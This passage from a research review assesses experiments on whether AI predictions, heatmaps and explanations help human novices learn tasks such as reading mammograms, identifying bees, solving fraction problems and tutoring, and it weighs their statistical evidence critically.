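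Förster and colleagues were more interested in whether the effect depended on people's prior knowledge. They counted anyone who had visited Germany or Israel as having more prior knowledge, which gave 340 people with more and 233 with less. They expected explanations to raise the scores of the less knowledgeable group more. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations of the score, each equal to about 1.9 pictures.

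| Estimated effect | Less prior knowledge | More prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations on how informative people found the feedback | 0.29 (p < 0.05) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Explanations directly on the score | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.18 (p < 0.1) |
| Finding the feedback informative on the score | 0.24 (p < 0.001) | 0.14 (p < 0.05) |

For the more knowledgeable group, explanations directly raised the score by about a third of a picture, although these people did not find the feedback any more informative. Participants in later focus groups suggested that knowledgeable people might learn without noticing. For the less knowledgeable group, explanations had an indirect effect. They made the feedback seem more informative, and people who found it informative scored higher. Multiplying the estimates for these two links gives an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, or about an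 eighth of a picture.

The second step in that chain may not be causal. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they couldn't randomize how informative people found the feedback. Someone with a good eye for architecture might score well and also find the highlighting easy to follow. Förster and colleagues acknowledge that only the effects of the explanations themselves have experimental support. The contrast between the two groups is also uncertain, because it rests on 0.18 passing a loose threshold and 0.06 failing it, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

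The paper's most prominent finding is that explanations improved the "learning outcome" of less knowledgeable people, which was their own rating of how much they had learned. Participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual scores, so people who felt they had learned more scored hardly any better.

The measure of prior knowledge was also crude. Someone who had spent a weekend in Munich counted as having prior knowledge of Jerusalem, and 249 of the participants came from Germany.

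Participants answered each picture before seeing feedback on it, so they could not raise their scores by copying the model's answer. But the total score counts all ten answers equally, including the first, which they gave before receiving any feedback. Comparing early answers with late ones, or adding a final test, would have shown more clearly whether anyone learned.

### Identifying wild bees before and after help

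Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, tested people before and after they worked with a model. They recruited 1,200 online workers to identify three species of wild bee that people often confuse. One is fuzzy and orange all over, while the other two have shiny brown abdomens and differ in the colour of the thorax, the middle part of the body. Participants could look at an example of each species at any time.

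Everyone identified ten bees alone, ten with the model's help and then ten more alone. The type of help differed between six groups of 200 people:

- the model's prediction
- the prediction and the model's confidence in it
- the prediction, the confidence and small image patches marked as relevant or irrelevant, which two groups saw in versions produced by different methods
- the prediction, the confidence and three similar pictures from the training data, again in two versions

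All six groups were more accurate while they had help, and explanations helped no more than predictions alone. No group did better on the final ten pictures than on its first ten. Given the size of the study, a large immediate benefit is unlikely under these conditions.

Those conditions were poor for learning, however. The researchers never told participants the true species. Each set of ten pictures included five for which the model gave the correct species a probability below 80%. Some of the model's predictions were wrong, and a beginner had no way to tell which. Participants earned six US cents per set of tasks, and the researchers mention tiredness as a possible reason for the low scores at the end. They also planned to exclude anyone with fewer than three correct answers in any set, which would remove careless participants but also someone who improved from two correct answers to eight.

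The experiment produced clearer evidence on whether people copy the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time. The figure was 52% with the model's confidence added, and between 45% and 48% with marked patches. With similar pictures, it rose to 63% for one method and 69% for the other. Only the figures for similar pictures support Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that explanations encourage people to copy mistakes. People may treat three pictures of similar bees as independent evidence for the model's answer, even though the same model selected them.

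Barigye's student thesis, *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, reached a similar result with skin images. Barigye randomly assigned 219 people to receive one of four kinds of explanation (typical cases, similar examples, heatmaps or text from ChatGPT) or none. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. This is weaker evidence than the bee study, because each group had only about 44 people and accuracy stayed low throughout. An experiment can't show which explanation teaches a task best if hardly anyone learns it. Participants became more confident, even after they had seen how badly they were doing.

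### Right answers with wrong explanations

In all of these experiments, people who saw a good explanation also saw a correct prediction, or at least had no reason to separate the two. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) deliberately separated them. The 160 participants classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, and finally six new ones alone. The language model GPT-4o supplied the predictions and explanations, and the researchers made sure every prediction was correct.

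For one group, they instructed GPT-4o to write wrong explanations. These pointed to features that were in the picture but described them as typical of the wrong style. For example, a participant might read, correctly, that a building was Art Nouveau, but the explanation would cite details that are characteristic of Art Deco.

The table shows average accuracy at each stage. The starting scores follow from the final scores and the improvements that the paper reports.

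| Help with the twelve pictures | Before | With help | Afterwards, alone | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Prediction | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 13.8 |
| Prediction and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 13.7 |
| Prediction and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 11.2 |

While they had help, people were less accurate with wrong explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.021). The paper's summary also says that wrong explanations impaired people's later ability to do the task alone, but the results don't establish this. In the final test, the group given wrong explanations scored 9.2 points below the group given correct ones (p = 0.085). The preprint, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), treated this difference as significant and counted the prediction as confirmed. The journal version uses the same figures but concludes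 that they don't support the prediction.

The group that later received correct explanations had started 6.7 points ahead, which accounts for most of the 9.2-point gap. The two groups' improvements differed by only 2.5 points. Correct explanations also produced no more improvement than predictions alone. With 40 people per group and six pictures in each test, however, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects in either direction.

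The researchers also point out that participants' accuracy fell further when wrong explanations were taken away than when correct ones were. This comparison can be misleading because the model's predictions were always right. Anyone who followed them scored well with help and lost that advantage without it, whether or not they had learned anything.

The evidence that wrong explanations affected people's reasons is better. After the test, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions against a correct account. People who had read wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only predictions (p = 0.046). The gap between wrong and correct explanations was smaller and not significant (p = 0.10). People who had read correct explanations scored no higher than those who had seen only predictions.

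The likely mechanism resembles a well-known memory effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes what people remember of it. A correct prediction gives the reader no reason to doubt the explanation beside it, so the reader finds the mentioned feature in the picture and connects it with the style. The wrong connection misleads the reader only later, when the same feature appears on a building of another style. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues compare this with models that are right for the wrong reasons, like the network that recognised diseased leaves by the agar around them.

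Participants could reopen a correct description of the three styles while they worked, which may have protected some of them from the wrong explanations. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, and each person's explanations were either all correct or all wrong, whereas real tools give a mix. An occasional wrong explanation might do less harm because the correct ones outweigh it, or more harm because the reader has learned to trust the tool.

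### Why filtered explanations overstate the benefit in use

The mammogram experiment filtered out wrong predictions, as well as correct predictions whose heatmaps highlighted the wrong place. The second group contains the kind of mistake that *Don't Be Fooled* created on purpose. A model can recognise a cancer and still highlight harmless tissue. A beginner who saw that heatmap beside a correct label might start to look for the wrong thing.

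How much the filter flatters the result depends on how often explanations mislead and how much damage they do. If a share s of the explanations are sound, the average effect on skill is roughly

s × benefit − (1 − s) × harm

Suppose a sound heatmap raises a beginner's accuracy by 2.5 points and a misleading one lowers it by 5. An experiment that shows only sound heatmaps (s = 1) would find a benefit of 2.5 points. If 80% of the heatmaps were sound, the benefit would fall to 1 point, and if fewer than two-thirds were, beginners would do better without heatmaps. The 5-point harm is invented, since no experiment described here has measured it precisely, and the calculation does not include any interaction between good and bad explanations.

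A hospital that trains beginners on old cases can apply the filter, because it already knows the labels and can ask a specialist to check the heatmaps. Explainable active learning can't, because its queries have no labels yet. Uncertainty sampling also tends to pick cases that the model handles badly, so annotators are likely to see explanations that are worse than the model's average. The mammogram experiment used better-than-average explanations.

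### Newer trials with surgeons and students

Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, used a model to explain learners' own performance to them. Twelve medical students practised closing a wound on a training board. For each step, such as passing the needle or tying the knot, the software measured how far the student's hand was turned and how far apart the thumb and index finger were. It compared these measurements with the averages of five experts and picked the three largest differences. Half of the students read a sentence about each difference and watched a short clip of an expert performing that step. The other half watched an expert place a whole stitch.

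After the feedback, students who saw the explanations moved closer to the experts' averages and the others moved slightly further away, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). With six students per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The measure is also limited, because using one's hands more like an expert doesn't necessarily produce a better stitch. Both groups' confidence rose by similar amounts.

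One newer trial did find a benefit. In Chen (2025), *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, university students wrote the abstract of an academic paper with a generative AI while a dashboard gave them feedback. Students with the full version, which explained the feedback, scored higher on a test of the principles of writing abstracts than students whose dashboard had only charts (p = 0.026), but their abstracts were no better. The full version was also interactive, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference in scores.

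Other recent experiments test whether people understand the model. In Wang, Zhang and Lim's *Transferable XAI* (2026), participants learned how one model weighs the risk factors for a disease, then how a related model differs. For example, chest pain may count for more in predicting heart disease than in predicting diabetes. Explaining how the two models were related helped people recall the factors and follow the second model's decisions. This knowledge could help a beginner in medicine, but only as far as the model's weights are medically correct.

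*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learn to predict how an AI will classify a curve. During training, they get the AI's own classification as feedback, and the heatmaps stay on the screen during the test. A high score would therefore show that people can read the heatmaps, which is a different skill from classifying curves without them.

### The experiments side by side

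The table compares the experiments that measured skill at a task. None of them waited even a day before the final test.

| Study | Task | People | Comparison group | Unaided test | Delay | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Finding cancer in mammograms | 249 | Same kind of labelled examples, no heatmaps | Four images in each of ten rounds | None | 84.7% against 82.4% in the last round; p = 0.077 overall |
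| Förster and colleagues | Matching street pictures to cities | 573 | Model's answers only | Answers before feedback; no final test | None | About a quarter of a picture in ten; not clearly more than chance |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Identifying wild bees | 1,200 | Predictions only, with or without confidence | Ten images before and ten after | None | No group improved |
| Barigye | Classifying skin images | 219 | No explanations | Separate test phase | None | No significant difference |
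| Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues | Recognising architectural styles | 160 | No help, or predictions only | Six images before and six after | None | Correct: same improvement as predictions alone; wrong: 2.5 points less than correct, not significant |
| Gomez and colleagues | Stitching a wound | 12 | Video of an expert | Practice trials, with feedback shown between them | None | No significant difference |

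Beginners clearly improved in the mammogram and architecture experiments. In both, everyone who improved had seen correct answers, either as labels on the study images or as predictions that were always right. People who saw no explanations improved about as much as those who did. The bee study had no reliable source of answers, and nobody improved. The tasks and participants differ too much for this pattern to prove anything, but it suggests that beginners learned mainly from correct answers.

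The pattern doesn't rule out that explanations help. In Mac Aodha and colleagues' lessons, adding heatmaps to correct labels helped beginners far more with eye scans and Chinese characters than with butterflies. Heatmaps may help most when beginners can't see where to look and the correct label doesn't make it obvious.

### Explanations with and without correct answers

A re-analysis of 74 studies supports this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the experiments in an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the experiments told participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers, so participants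 had little chance to learn.

The researchers measured synergy, in standard deviations, as the performance of the person and AI together minus that of whichever does better alone. A positive value means that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

| What participants received | Number of results | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and correct answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
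| Explanations without correct answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The rows differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the analysis gives a 97% probability that seeing correct answers is associated with higher synergy when people also have explanations. Without explanations, seeing correct answers made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need to see outcomes before they can judge when to trust an explanation.

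Synergy doesn't measure whether a person has learned the task. Suppose a person scores 70% alone, a model scores 85%, and together they score 83%. Synergy is negative because the pair scored lower than the model alone, even though the person did much better with help. A person can also raise synergy by learning when to follow the model, without becoming more skilled at the task. Berger and colleagues saw this in three experiments with detailed records, where people gradually aligned their answers with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals about its quality.

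The finding matters for explainable active learning because annotators usually work under the conditions in the second row. They see explanations but don't find out whether their answers were right, unless someone later tells them the result of an outside check.

All of these results come from comparing different studies, which also differ in many other ways. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to see correct answers or not. A larger version of the mammogram experiment could randomly assign people to four groups, with or without heatmaps and with or without correct answers after each case. If Berger and colleagues' explanation also holds for learning the task, heatmaps should raise unaided accuracy only among people who see the correct answers.

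## Experiments on effort: when help stops people learning

An explanation might teach people in one experiment and not in another partly because the experiments differ in whether people have access to correct answers, and in how much of the task the help leaves them to do. An inspector who sees the verdict "defective" beside a heatmap can agree without looking closely at the part, but one who sees only the heatmap still has to decide what it means.

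### Explanations without an answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this difference with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact. The AI was simulated and always right.

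The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different form of AI help. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these they found out only whether they were right, and after others they read an explanation too. The measure of learning was the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

learning = (last − first) / (1 − first)

Here "first" and "last" are the shares of first and third questions answered correctly. Going from 50% to 70% gives a score of 0.4. If the share fell, the researchers divided by "first" instead.

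| AI help on the second question | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of AI help improved answers to the second question. But only the explanation without a recommendation taught people more than hearing "right" or "wrong" (p = 0.0007), and repeating the experiment with new participants confirmed the result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who received a recommendation did not need to think about the explanation. People who read only that avocados contain a lot of fat had to find the avocado and work out which meal to choose.

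No experiment compared all three forms of AI help directly. The explanation-only experiment recruited mostly paid workers and the other two mostly unpaid volunteers, but the repeat used only volunteers, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the result. The screen layout might explain it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise.

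The explanations also differed from those in most explainable active learning. "Avocados contain a lot of fat" is a fact about food that people can apply to the next meal. A list of feature weights describes only what the model relied on, so it would not teach people about the subject even if the prediction were removed from the screen.

### Explaining why the likely choice is wrong

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the model's choice. Their contrastive explanation mentions only the differences between that choice and the one a person would probably make.

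Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates. They then read that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

To predict the likely human choice, the researchers fitted a scoring formula to the unaided choices of laypeople. They fitted the same kind of formula to an exercise expert's rankings, which gave each consideration an expert weight. The software finds the contrast by subtracting one set of weighted scores from the other:

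difference = w × g(person, AI's choice) − w × g(person, likely human choice)

Here g measures how well an exercise suits the person on each consideration, such as intensity or flexibility, and w contains the expert weights. Suppose the weighted scores for flexibility and muscle are 2 and 1 for pilates, and 0 and 2 for resistance training. The differences are +2 and −1, so flexibility favours pilates and muscle favours resistance training. GPT-4 turns these differences into sentences.

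The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right 71% of the time. The table shows accuracy on the last five questions, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

| Help with the 14 questions | Later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |
| Own answer first, then contrast with that answer | 43% |
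| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Explanations that drew a contrast with the predicted choice led people to make better unaided decisions than ordinary explanations did (p = 0.02). The gain was about two extra correct answers for every five people. This is among the best evidence that the content of an explanation affects what people learn, because both groups saw recommendations from the same AI. The test came immediately afterwards, so it is unknown whether the gain lasted.

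The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which could have made those groups look better.

Contrastive explanations did not make participants less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, which they followed 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. In those cases, the contrastive explanation compared the AI's suggestion with an alternative that was also wrong, so the comparison could not show participants the right answer.

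### Puzzles and fractions after the help has gone

In two experiments from 2026, people could request answers until the researchers took the help away. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people arrange six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants first worked alone, then for 20 minutes under their assigned condition, then alone again. Two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for the position of one randomly chosen object. Each request lost them either 0.1 or 0.18 points, and each solved puzzle earned one point.

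The researchers assigned the cost of help at random, so differences between the groups can show its effect. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. Between the two unaided stages, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests and the difference in improvement between cheap help and no AI were significant only in a one-sided test at the 0.10 level.

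The groups differed more clearly in how long they took afterwards. The cheap-help group averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI (p = 0.01). Cheap help seems to have left people slower, though both groups were equally accurate.

People chose for themselves whether to ask, so the researchers could only observe how asking was related to skill. Those who asked at least once later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and those who never asked placed 3.86. Wu and colleagues also measured each person's "solo share", the average fraction of time on a puzzle before the first request. Someone who asks after 30 seconds of a two-minute puzzle has a solo share of 0.25 for that puzzle. Their statistical model estimates person i's change in ability as

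δᵢ = α₀ + α₁θᵢ + α₂Soloᵢ + error

where θᵢ is ability at the start. The estimate of α₂ was 0.125, with a 95% credible interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked longer alone tended to improve slightly more. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement.

The solo-share result is fragile. People without access to the AI had a solo share of 1 whether they were determined or not, so the measure partly reflects the assigned group. When the researchers accounted for the groups, the interval widened to include zero. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because someone who improves quickly at the puzzles needs help later or not at all.

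The other experiment tested the effect of access to an AI on many more people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The 585 people in the analysis each solved three easy problems alone, then 11 practice problems, then three test problems alone. During practice, 308 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-5. The researchers had given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The other 277 practised without AI.

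The AI group solved more problems during practice but fewer in the test. The last three rows of the table divide the AI group by how people said they had used the AI.

| Group | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised without AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Practised with AI | 308 | 71% | 10% |
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
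| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The six-point difference between the groups with and without AI was significant (p = 0.019). Some of the difference may come from people remembering one problem, because one of the three test problems had also appeared in practice. The control group had solved that problem by hand, while many people in the AI group had presumably copied the answer.

### Selection, lost motivation and missed practice

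The most likely common explanation is that answers let people skip the step they need to practise. That step was applying a fact to two meals in the nutrition questions and doing the calculation in the fraction problems. But similar results could also occur if people who ask for answers differ from those who don't, or if people stop trying when they lose their help.

Selection clearly affects the comparisons between kinds of user. The 37 people who ignored GPT-5 practised under almost the same conditions as the control group, but solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. They can't have learned fractions from software they didn't use, so they were probably more skilled or determined to begin with. The 189 who asked for answers may have been less skilled or determined, although the groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly. Selection may also have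 affected the disc game results in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Players who reasoned aloud on at least 40% of their turns later held 1.78 more discs per unaided game than players who had never had AI, but they had not been assigned to reason aloud.

Selection can distort a randomised experiment if researchers exclude people based on a score that the treatment affects. In their first fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only six of 191 from the AI group, where weak participants could pass by copying answers. Among those who remained, the control group solved 74% of the test problems and the AI group solved 57%. In the second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers excluded people based on scores from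 before the practice, and the difference shrank from 17 percentage points to six. Selection probably explains much of the first result, but not the second.

Lost motivation is harder to rule out. The AI group lost access to GPT-5 without warning, and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the AI group's skip rate was about three percentage points higher. Even if people would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the six-point difference. The AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems it attempted, about 79% compared with 83%. But people who had lost interest may have worked less carefully on those problems.

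A third experiment by Liu and colleagues points more strongly to motivation. After practising on reading questions with AI, people answered 76% of the test questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group. Adults are unlikely to become worse readers in 13 minutes, so reduced effort is a more plausible explanation than lost skill.

In the nutrition experiments, the best-supported account is that people engage less with an explanation when they already have the answer. Selection doesn't explain the results well, because the researchers randomly assigned facts to the different kinds of help. Nor does a general loss of motivation, because everyone answered all the kinds of question in mixed order, and a tired or uninterested participant would have done worse on all of them.

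A longer experiment suggests that skipping the thinking and losing motivation can reinforce each other. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani trained more than 200 students from chess clubs for 12 weeks on the platform described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Everyone received alerts when a strong move was available, and feedback after moving. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move. Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. The button group also finished fewer training games and felt less of a sense of accomplishment.

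According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for a move every three or four turns. The gap remained in tests weeks after training, so a brief drop in motivation when the button disappeared can't explain it. But the experiment can't separate the harm of seeing answers from the harm of playing fewer games.

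But less effort doesn't always mean less learning. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on clear writing, then randomly assigned them to rewrite a cover letter with an AI tool, rewrite it alone or skip the practice. The tool instantly produced a letter that followed the lesson. People who used it made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone, but wrote better letters without it afterwards. A day later, they were still ahead by 0.41 standard deviations. In another experiment, people who only read an AI-written example improved as much as those who practised with the tool.

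GPT-4o scored the letters, and it might give higher scores to writing that resembles an AI's. But when human readers chose the letter more likely to win an interview, they also preferred those from the AI group (54% against 50%). The benefit therefore seems real, although smaller by this measure.

The writing and fraction results are compatible if help harms learning only when it replaces practice that would have taught more. Writers who practised alone were no better a day later than people who had skipped practice, so the AI group gave up little and gained a good example. A finished letter also shows the principles of good writing, whereas "11/20" doesn't show how to multiply fractions. The results for contrastive explanations fit this account too, because people learned more from them without reporting greater mental effort.

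Results from classrooms are also mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised the practice scores of the high-school mathematics students mentioned earlier by 48% but lowered their unaided exam scores by 17%. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to guide students instead of answering directly reduced the harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 572 students in which those learning Esperanto with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but did not score significantly differently in the exam. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students on a proof course who had earlier access to an AI scored higher on homework, but not significantly differently in an exam without it.

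### Labelling before or after seeing the model's answer

These findings suggest that annotators might learn more if they judged each example before seeing the model's answer. No published experiment appears to have tested this with people training a model. The nearest evidence, from the experiments on food and exercise, gives little support to the idea that changing the order is enough.

In the nutrition experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only "right" or "wrong". People who answered first and then read the explanation together with a definite "right" or "wrong" learned much more (0.354 against 0.121). Both groups that read explanations had answered first, so answering first can't alone account for the difference. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read the explanation more carefully when it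 is feedback on their answer than when it is optional advice from an AI. An annotator who answers first would usually be in the first group's weaker position, because the model's disagreement doesn't prove that the annotator is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment. People who answered before seeing the contrast went on to score 43%, while people who first saw a contrast with a predicted answer went on to score 47%. The difference favoured showing the model's answer first, but it was not significant. Those who answered first also felt less competent and less free to decide, perhaps because the AI seemed to be correcting them.

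Delaying help did not improve learning in a related experiment either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had to read alone for the first ten minutes (p = 0.066). Reading a text differs from committing to an answer, so this is only indirect evidence about labelling.

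Recording the annotator's own answer first still benefits the model, because the model's suggestion can't anchor that label. But it also takes longer. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, AI suggestions cut the average time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds. Much of this saving might disappear if annotators had to label each video themselves before seeing the AI's suggestions.

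Showing an explanation without a prediction is more promising, but it would need adapting. A box around a broken letter reveals the verdict "defective" almost as clearly as the word does. A reference card describing how real breaks differ from dust would leave the inspector with a decision to make, and would still be useful on the next part. But someone would have to write the card, and the software would have to select the right one even when the model was unsure. The nutrition experiments can't show what happens when the software selects the wrong card, because their AI never made a mistake.

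Anyone testing these options would need to account for what people learn from labelling itself. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled examples of social influence became faster and more confident, and noticed more about the speakers' intentions and the possible consequences.

*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes an experiment on a different task, but its design would also suit labelling. One group gets help immediately, another gets the same help after working alone, and a third gets none. All three then work unaided. In a labelling version, the first group would confirm or reject the model's answer, the second would label each example before seeing the model's answer, and the third would label without seeing it. Telling half of each group the true answers afterwards would show whether labelling first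 helps only people who can find out that they were wrong.

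## Experiments on teaching knowledge that nobody has written down

To write a reference card for inspectors, somebody has to be able to describe how a broken letter differs from a speck of dust. An inspector with twenty years' experience may tell them apart at a glance but be unable to say how. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can use but can't fully put into words. A model can have unwritten knowledge too. A chess program that taught itself by playing may choose moves for reasons that no human player knows. In both cases, the only material to teach from is a record of decisions.

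Spitzer, Kühl and Goutier (2022), in *Training Novices*, proposed using a model to pass on experts' tacit knowledge. Experts label examples, a model learns from the labels, and novices learn from the model's predictions and explanations, even after the experts have retired. The mammogram experiment later tried a version of this idea, and the heatmaps added little. One difficulty is that a label records only what the expert decided. A record of work done by talking, such as teaching, contains much more.

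### A guide drawn from experts' replies

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used such a record to train mathematics tutors. They had 700 short exchanges from online lessons with young children, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Each exchange had two replies, one from the novice tutor who gave the lesson and one that an expert teacher wrote later. In one exchange, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

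The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges with both replies and asked it to describe the experts' thinking as a series of steps. The guide it produced had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with encouragement.

They compared this guide with one based on what experts had said about their own thinking. In an earlier project, researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three decisions: what kind of error the pupil has made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy should achieve. The second and third each have about ten options.

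Cho and colleagues recruited 500 online workers who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone saw three exchanges with expert replies. Four groups also read a guide and saw how two of its steps applied to those replies. Participants then wrote their own replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o gave each reply two scores from 0 to 10, one for caring and one for usefulness, meaning how well it helped the pupil find and correct the mistake without giving away the answer. The table shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored, averaged over the two scores.

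| Guidance | People analysed | Experts' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three decisions from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the exchanges | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide beat the one from the interviews by 0.52 points (p < 0.01) and beat the other three conditions. Novices who read it scored about as well as the experts, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.61 points behind the experts to 0.78 ahead.

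### Kinder replies, but not clearly more useful ones

Most of the advantage over the interview guide came from the caring score, where the difference was 0.82 points (p < 0.001). The average difference across the two scores was 0.52, so the difference in usefulness must have been about 0.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.65). The caring score was probably higher because the second step of the higher-scoring guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, while the interview guide lists encouragement as one of many options. About 60% of the replies in the higher-scoring group opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guide GPT-4o had written without seeing the exchanges.

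If expert tutors are kind to pupils but don't think to mention it in an interview, GPT-4o did recover something they had left unsaid. But advice to encourage pupils has already been written down elsewhere. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, using either the eight-step guide or general teaching tips from two college websites. The overall scores did not differ significantly. Replies based on the guide were more useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, while those based on the tips were at least as caring. No group of novices received the general tips, so it is unknown whether novices would have done as well with them.

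The format of the guides may matter as much as their source. Anyone can follow the instruction "Acknowledge the student's effort", but "determine the strategy" requires a novice to choose from ten options. The four experts might have produced an equally good checklist if asked for one. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a language model can turn a record of experts' replies into a guide that novices find easy to apply, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

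The scoring is another limitation, because no pupil read any of these replies. GPT-4o both wrote the guides and scored the replies, although Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave a similar pattern of scores. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, GPT-4o's rankings agreed with theirs more closely on caring (a correlation of 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54).

The comparison with no guidance could make the guides look more effective than they were. The researchers excluded between six and 15 people from each group with a guide, some for failing a question about its steps, but only one person from the group without one.

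### Tutor CoPilot in real lessons

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial of a tool based on the same interviews, and this trial did measure pupils' results. The tool adds a button to the software of a company that tutors pupils in mathematics by online chat. When a tutor presses it, GPT-4 receives the latest messages and suggests several replies, each using a different strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all. Some companies give customer-support agents similar tools.

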